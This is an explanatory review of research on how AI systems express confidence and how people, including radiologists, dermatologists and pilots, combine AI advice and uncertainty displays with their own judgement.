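A hedge could be more useful if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle task. A person described a piece, and an AI system that could see all the pieces chose one and reported what it had done. The researchers asked 210 people to read these exchanges and decide whether to accept each move.

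When people saw only the system's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The description alone accounts for part of the improvement, but people were clearly able to make use of a hedge when it accompanied a wrong move.

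The researchers already knew which moves were wrong, so they could place hedges more accurately than any chatbot could. They also tried adding hedges where the model's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. Those estimates were barely better than chance at identifying errors, and the hedges did not help people make better decisions. The value of a hedge therefore depends on how well the model can identify its own mistakes and whether its wording reflects this.

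### How well current models express their confidence

Older models were poor at expressing their uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. The best recent models do much better on short questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and told them to give a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25%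 confidence would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, did worst at 0.367, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as honest confidence, and a single volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

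Strong models can still be badly overconfident about difficult work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems in the main analysis was a 62% chance of success, but it solved nine of them (10%).

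The forecasts still contained useful information. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a chance of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but would greatly overestimate the model's chances by taking the percentages literally. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems, since a list of problems that look solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and its confidence in a finished proof could be more accurate.

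Most chatbot users don't ask for a percentage, so the model's choice of words matters more. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether a phrase such as "it is likely" reflects a consistent level of confidence. Liu and Cohan measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing each hedge, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

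For GPT-5, using the average confidence behind a hedge to predict the confidence behind a new sentence gave an average error of 11 percentage points on the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. So someone who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in one subject could misread it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on a different set was only 12 points, but its average confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another, so its choice of hedge revealed little about its confidence.

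Models tended to rank their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions. For most models, however, much of that consistency came from the difference between sentences with and without a hedge. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is. Liu and Cohan compared words with the model's internal confidence, which may itself be wrong.

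A model also seems to lose information when it reports its confidence in numbers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then confidence expressed in words, and finally stated percentages. All were better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

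How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy can vary greatly between languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and in African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 43 points for internal probabilities. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. Speakers of these African languages therefore have more reason to distrust a chatbot's stated confidence, although its answers may sound just as sure as they do in English.

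### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Since models can't reliably hedge in the right places, designers might prefer to keep the model's wording and add a warning. Steyvers and colleagues point out that developers already caution users against accepting a chatbot's output uncritically. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared such a warning with two other changes in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

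The control group saw the advice with a short explanation. The other groups saw one of these versions:

- a disclaimer that told people to verify the information, attached to every answer;
- highlighting on uncertain words, in red for tokens to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and in pink for those between 37% and 61%;
- an implicit answer, in which the model argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

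The table shows how often people followed the advice when it differed from their own answer. For the jars, advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

| What participants saw | Law: right advice | Law: wrong advice | Jars: good advice | Jars: bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
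| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the law questions, highlighting made people follow right advice 14 points less often and wrong advice 18 points less often. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but the pattern looks more like general caution than better judgement. The implicit answer made people somewhat more selective, and they followed wrong advice 19 points less often and right advice 8 points less often. On the jars, however, it left them equally likely to follow good and bad advice. Many probably didn't bother to finish the calculation.

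The disclaimer worked best on the law questions. People followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, and the ratio between the two improved significantly (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer appeared under every answer, right or wrong. Like Kim's random hedges, it may have led people to examine the advice more carefully.

This result is also fragile. The researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The disclaimer did not produce a similar improvement on the jar task, and none of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers on either task. Over time, people might also stop noticing a warning that never changes.

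A weakness of highlighting is that a token's probability measures how predictable the wording is. A model may split the probability between "big" and "large" even when it has no uncertainty about the fact, and it may give a false name a high probability. Participants learned that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version.

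*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a different response to the same kind of display. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting its errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. When the display instead marked uncertain relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking the answer, whereas Kim's hedges were useful because they prompted people to check.

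### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people who rejected the AI's answer had to give another. Outside the laboratory, they can also say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to an AI changes how willing people are to do so. The five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

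In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added, no payment for accuracy | 812 in all | 17% | 1% |
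| Confidence ratings added, payment for accuracy | | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings, no payment for accuracy | 843 in all | 32% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings, frequent reminders of payment | | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically, no payment | 853 in all | 35% | 1% |
| AI answers shown automatically, payment | | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large and appeared every time, including when people saw the AI's answer without asking for it. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. Some must therefore have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached. People with the AI were also much more confident, rating their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without it.

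Paying people helped somewhat. They asked for the AI's advice less often and got more questions right when they had it, but they still rarely declined to answer. Under these payment rules, answering makes money on average only if one is more than 50% sure. In the experiment with frequent reminders, people with the AI got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, so they would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI would have lost about 3 cents.

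People using a chatbot that is usually right have a good reason to say "I don't know" less often, and the participants had no way of knowing that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The researchers also checked some newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found that these models were often right on all but the hardest question. They did not vary how certain the AI's answers sounded, and more people might have declined to answer if the AI had said "I'm not sure" when it was likely to be wrong.

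## How professionals combine their judgement with AI predictions

Most participants in the experiments on ranges, scores and hedges were students or members of the public, who rarely had information about a case that the AI lacked. Professionals often have such information. For example, a radiologist may know that a patient has been coughing for weeks, while an AI given only the X-ray can't take the cough into account. Her knowledge can help when the AI's prediction is uncertain, but she still has to combine the two.

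### Radiologists with the AI's probabilities on screen

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine their judgement with AI predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed past patients using four sets of information: the chest X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each medical condition on a list.

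The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or central chest. For each patient and finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answer, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The researchers then measured how far each radiologist's probability was from 1 if the finding was present, or from 0 if it was absent. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a finding that was present would have an error of 0.70.

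The radiologists' average error was 0.226 when they saw only the X-ray. Adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, which could easily be chance. Yet the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they did take its predictions into account. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see its predictions.

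A lack of information about uncertainty can't explain this result, because the radiologists saw the AI's probability on the screen. They had also read about the AI's accuracy, seen its predictions for 50 example X-rays, and had to correctly answer a question about what an 80% probability means before starting. But no group saw the AI's verdict without a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probabilities helped more than a plain "present" or "absent" would have.

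The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent (a probability below 20%), but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident that the finding was absent.

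The average effect depends partly on the reference answer. When Agarwal and colleagues measured radiologists' error against the specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, the AI reduced the error slightly, by 0.006. When they used the other participants' readings of the X-rays as the reference, the AI increased the error by 0.019 and was more accurate than only 48% of the radiologists. They report that the pattern of help and harm stayed the same under these changes.

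### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. These rules are simplest when expressed in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 40% is odds of 40/60, or about 0.67. New evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, and the researchers gave each part a weight:

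log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The ideal decision-maker has b = 1 and d = 1. She also measures the strength of the AI's evidence among patients who look the same to her, so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice.

In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. If the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds by 10, radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. It wastes useful advice, but it can't explain why the AI made some judgements worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right probability than she began.

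The harm comes from a second mistake, *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. The radiologist and the AI work from the same X-ray, so she has already considered much of the evidence behind the AI's prediction. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 patients have a certain condition, and that the radiologist looks for a faint shadow. The AI detects the shadow too, along with details she can't see.

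| Radiologist sees | AI's probability | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Shadow | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| No shadow | 10% | 800 | 80 |

Suppose a radiologist uses a perfectly calibrated AI. She sees a shadow and puts the chance of the condition at 40%, because 80 of the 200 patients with shadows have it. Then she reads that the AI gives 30%. She should lower her estimate to 30%, because the AI's prediction already takes into account the shadow and other details that make the condition less likely.

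If she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, she will raise her estimate. Only 16% of all patients have the condition, so a score of 30% looks like a reason for concern. It raises the odds from 160/840 to 30/70, a factor of 2.25. Applying the same factor to her own odds of 40/60 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%, which counts the shadow twice. If she also gives the AI as little weight as the radiologists did, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, she ends up at about 46%. The low weight makes the error smaller, but she is still further from the truth than before she saw the AI's prediction.

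This is roughly what happened in the experiment. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, but the ideal decision-maker would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the AI's evidence would be interpreted by someone who assumed it was independent.

| If treated as independent, the AI's evidence | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
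|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and does not look too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Points the right way but looks too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments was almost exactly offset by smaller losses in the rest.

The evidence for the second mistake is stronger than the evidence for the first. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for overconfidence and underconfidence, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence, which suggests that radiologists underweighted both about equally. The model in which they ignore the overlap still fitted best. But the researchers had not registered this comparison of models in advance, and they don't claim to know how radiologists reason. Some may have misunderstood what the AI's probability already included.

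A radiologist can't tell from a calibrated probability how much of the AI's evidence she has already counted. The adjusted scores that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose would help because they are calibrated separately for each level of the user's confidence. If her own estimate was 40% and the adjusted score was 30%, she could adopt 30% without working out how much her evidence overlapped with the AI's.

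### Which radiologists gain

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, only 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data to look for traits that might predict who benefits. It included all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction, and counted an assessment as correct if the radiologist's probability was on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, or about one more correct assessment in every 190.

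This small gain doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two results use different measures and cover different findings. Most of the 15 findings are rare, so someone who always answered "absent" would also be right well over 90% of the time. The gain could come from fewer false alarms, so it doesn't show that radiologists missed less disease.

Martin focused mainly on two traits, a radiologist's accuracy without the AI and the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI (p = 0.026). Among those with a similar gap, radiologists whose accuracy without the AI was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less, presumably because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

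The first association makes sense, because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong has a better idea of when to defer. But it is not very robust. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands of confidence, or when he looked only at the 159 radiologists in the largest part of the experiment. An association also doesn't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

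### Dermatologists who held firm, and radiologists who gave way

Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists mostly kept to their own opinions, like the national-security professionals who discounted advice however it was labelled. The 223 participants had an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time.

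Dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept the right answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had adopted every AI answer.

The scoring exaggerates how stubborn the dermatologists were. Ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. If a dermatologist rates a malignant lesion 30 and the AI rates it 80, she has to move 62% of the way towards the AI's rating before her answer counts as right. If she starts at a correct 70 and the AI wrongly rates the lesion 20, moving 20% of the way makes her answer wrong. The rule therefore made it easier for a right answer to become wrong than for a wrong one to become right, which may be why the dermatologists appear no better than chance at telling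 good advice from bad. But they did rely on the AI very little, moving on average only about a tenth of the way towards its rating.

The AI's ratings also didn't help the dermatologists decide when to follow it, because the researchers placed each rating at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, whether the advice was right or wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but those with more than five years' experience gained about as much accuracy as the others.

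In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists can rely too much on AI advice. Radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but for only 45.5% when it was wrong. The drop was even larger for less experienced radiologists.

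Several differences in study design could explain why the results diverged. The dermatologists gave an answer before they saw the advice, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. The mammogram readers saw the suggestion from the start. They had also begun with a set of mammograms for which every suggestion was right, which may have encouraged them to trust the rest.

The two studies also measure different things. The experienced readers always had a suggestion, so 82.3% isn't their accuracy when working alone. If they would have been right 65% of the time without a suggestion, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The drop of 37 points combines these two effects, so it can't be compared directly with the 14% of cases in which dermatologists gave up a right answer.

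Experience may protect doctors from wrong AI advice more when they can check it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI that marked suspicious spots. The researchers chose ten of the scans because the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The three least experienced radiologists were sure that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were sure in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

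An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and recognise a loop, but a suggested category for a whole mammogram doesn't indicate what to check. This explanation is tentative because there were only three readers at each level. The same AI also helped the inexperienced readers find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. Some of the pressure to follow an AI may be legal rather than psychological, since two radiologists said they would feel legally compelled to follow up its findings even when they doubted them.

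Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice in prose. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. He also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had received training in AI. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, so it doesn't establish how large the harm is in practice.

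### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might correct these mistakes over time if they saw how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians and an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

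Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because that was the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. At these rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To check the labels, she would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the typical physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. In the other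 group, where physicians left about 13 untreated, their average rating was nearly correct.

The physicians learned much less than the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment, who saw after each trial whether the AI had been right. This is partly because the physicians found out only whether a patient recovered, which depended on their own choice and on luck. Feedback in medical practice is usually closer to what the physicians received.

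In another experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the drug had no effect on anyone. Physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels, so some of the overestimation may have arisen without the AI. The labels came with no statement of their reliability, and a warning might have led physicians to withhold the drug from more of the "highly sensitive" patients to see what happened.

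### Assigning each case to a person or a model

If doctors combine AI predictions with their own judgement badly, a hospital could stop asking them to. It could use the AI's probability to decide who handles each case, without showing it to anyone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well this would work with three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For each level of the AI's probability, they chose the option with the lowest

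m × expected loss from wrong decisions + cost of the radiologist's time.

Here m is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. The loss treats a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient, so if m is $1,000, paying a radiologist is worthwhile only where she prevents the equivalent of at least one missed diagnosis per 100 patients.

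For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. The AI should decide the rest however high the cost, because it is more accurate than radiologists when it gives the finding a low probability. Most of the radiologists' cases should go to one who doesn't see the AI's prediction, because the prediction is uncertain in those cases and seeing it leads to worse decisions. The researchers conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly handle separate cases instead of working on the same ones together.

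Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, developed this idea with the physician Eric Topol in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an account from the radiological society that publishes the journal, describes their three proposed arrangements:

- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
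- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- A triage system gives some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

The first two arrangements divide the work by task, so the radiologist and the AI don't answer the same question. Only the third needs a reliable way to tell which cases the AI can handle. Rajpurkar and Topol present these arrangements as proposals to test, and call for pilot programmes in real clinics.

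MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial whose results Sánchez summarises, is the closest thing to a large test of triage. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a system in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000).

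These results are impressive, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the AI's assessment. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from triage and how much from assistance, and it didn't test leaving cases to the AI alone. In another trial that Sánchez describes, an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. It identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. This shows that an AI can do a narrow task by itself, but it doesn't show whether an AI can recognise which cases to refer to a specialist.

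The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues is weaker evidence than a trial, because it uses readings by radiologists who did not know that anyone might sort the cases. If a hospital sends radiologists only the cases the AI is unsure about, they will soon realise this and might read those cases differently. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and also that they considered one finding at a time. An AI may be confident about a patient's lungs but unsure about the heart. A radiologist then has to look at the X-ray anyway, so leaving the lungs to the AI saves little time.

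Mistakes the AI makes with high confidence are a more serious concern, because no radiologist would see them. A hospital can measure its AI's error rate on past cases, but the rate may change with new patients or equipment. Sánchez cites a widely deployed warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the system, it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A triage rule that relied on such scores would assign many patients to the wrong reader. Regularly checking a random sample of the AI's cases would reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved.

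Doctors may also lose skills if they see fewer cases or rely on AI for the cases they see. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop. Triage would keep radiologists in practice on difficult cases, but trainees also need easy ones to learn what normal looks like.

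Vinas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for humans to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare and to accept or reject its output. A system that cleared X-rays by itself would be hard to reconcile with a duty to review each result. But Vinas and colleagues' experiment, like the one on mammograms, suggests that a doctor's review may catch fewer errors than such a rule relies on it to catch.

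Assistance also works well in some settings, so the case for separating the roles doesn't apply everywhere. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, an AI that pointed out possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Like the marks on the brain scans, these alerts showed doctors where to look, and doctors could check each one themselves, whereas a probability for a whole X-ray gives them no specific spot to check.

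Even for chest X-rays, the best division of labour depends on two mistakes that radiologists make, which are weighing the AI's evidence incorrectly and not allowing for its overlap with their own. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for an ideal decision-maker who makes neither mistake. Assuming a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and a human who could see its predictions would handle most of the others.

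## Experiments that show professionals the model's uncertainty

Agarwal and colleagues showed the AI's probability to every radiologist who saw its prediction, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the probability from that of the prediction. To separate them, researchers have to give two groups of professionals the same advice and show only one group how uncertain the model is. They also have to score responses to right and wrong advice separately, to tell better judgement from general caution or general trust. Few experiments with professionals do both.

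### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, or suddenly lose lift. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who misjudges the problem can make it worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a decision aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence.

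Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also judged the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of showing professionals a model's uncertainty. The outcome was whether the aircraft stalled, which matters more than what the pilots thought of the aid. The comparison was also demanding, because the other pilots had the same aid and knew its overall reliability.

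The reversals suggest that pilots used the display selectively, since they switched responses when the first one was failing. But the abstract doesn't give separate rates for following right and wrong advice, so some of the benefit could have come from pilots watching the aircraft more closely in general. The simulator also let them see almost immediately whether a response was working. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, or never find out, so a display that helps pilots correct themselves might help her less.

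### Varying how much uncertainty doctors see

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025), 101 health professionals and advanced medical students received AI diagnoses in an online experiment. Each participant saw one of three versions, with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both the moderate and the large amount gave participants a more accurate idea of how the AI worked and reduced the mental effort of using it.

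The abstract doesn't say whether the three groups differed in how appropriately they relied on the AI. It reports a mediation analysis, the method that Dietvorst and colleagues used to test whether confidence explained people's bets. The method splits the effect of a display into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b.

Here *a* is how much the display improves people's understanding of the AI, and *b* is how much more appropriate their reliance is for each extra point of understanding. The direct effect is the part of the display's effect on reliance that doesn't come through understanding. Jaki and colleagues found that understanding and mental effort each accounted for a significant part of the effect on appropriate reliance.

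That result doesn't establish that the uncertainty information improved reliance overall. For example, the information might raise understanding by 1 point, and each point might go with a rate of appropriate reliance that is 6 percentage points higher. The effect through understanding would then be 6 percentage points. If the display also distracted people and lowered the rate by 6 points, the total effect would be zero and patients would be no better off, but the analysis could still find significant mediation.

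Participants were randomly assigned to see the uncertainty information, so a is a fair estimate of its effect. Their understanding of the AI was not randomly assigned. Those who understood it well may have been more experienced or attentive, and may have relied on it more appropriately for that reason. Testing b properly would require changing people's understanding separately, for instance by training a random half of them.

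Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of uncertainty information works best, but the results in the abstract only weakly support preferring it to a large amount. The large amount did not make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency explained none of the effect on reliance. The large amount did improve the two factors that mattered in the analysis.

### More trust and faster reviews

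Surgeons who treat tuberculosis of the spine need to know exactly how far the infection extends. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that outlines the infected area on an MRI scan. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans with the AI's outline. For half of the scans, they also saw a heatmap of where the AI's outline was uncertain, which was the only planned difference between the two conditions.

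| | Outline only | Outline and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, but none of them shows that physicians made better decisions. The quality ratings are a reason for caution, because physicians thought the outlines were better when a heatmap accompanied them, even though the same AI drew all the outlines and the researchers had balanced the two sets of scans.

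The researchers picked ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful heatmap should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones. Duan and colleagues report trust by the physicians' seniority but not by outline quality, so the increase could include misplaced trust in poor outlines. The saving of 6.6 seconds is welcome if it came from areas the AI had got right, but dangerous if physicians spent less time on its errors.

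The heatmap did contain information that physicians could have used. Among 50 test patients, the AI misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the least uncertain third of cases and 18.4% in the most uncertain third. In four of five scans with obvious failures, the heatmap highlighted the area that the AI had got wrong. However, the experiment didn't test whether physicians found the errors.

Trust rose by 0.9 points among residents and by 0.4 among the most senior physicians. Because the study had only three physicians at each level, Duan and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis to test. Even if it holds, the larger increase may not be beneficial, because residents may also be the least able to notice when an outline is wrong. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, a study of 131 medical students in Singapore and China, likewise found that explanations and uncertainty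 information made AI more usable, but greater usability doesn't necessarily make diagnoses more accurate.

### Certainty bundled with explanations

The largest of these experiments with doctors changed two things at once. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to diagnose the same images of melanomas and harmless moles three times, at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked without AI in the first round and saw an AI's diagnosis in the second.

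In the third round, the AI's diagnosis came with an explanation that named the suspicious or reassuring features the AI had detected, marked them on the image, and described the evidence for each as strong or weak. The researchers counted a prediction as certain if the AI gave at least one feature a calibrated score above 0.7. No clinician saw how certain the AI was without also seeing an explanation.

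| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis, explanation and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Clinicians' confidence when the AI was certain (1–10) | – | 7.54 | 7.82 |
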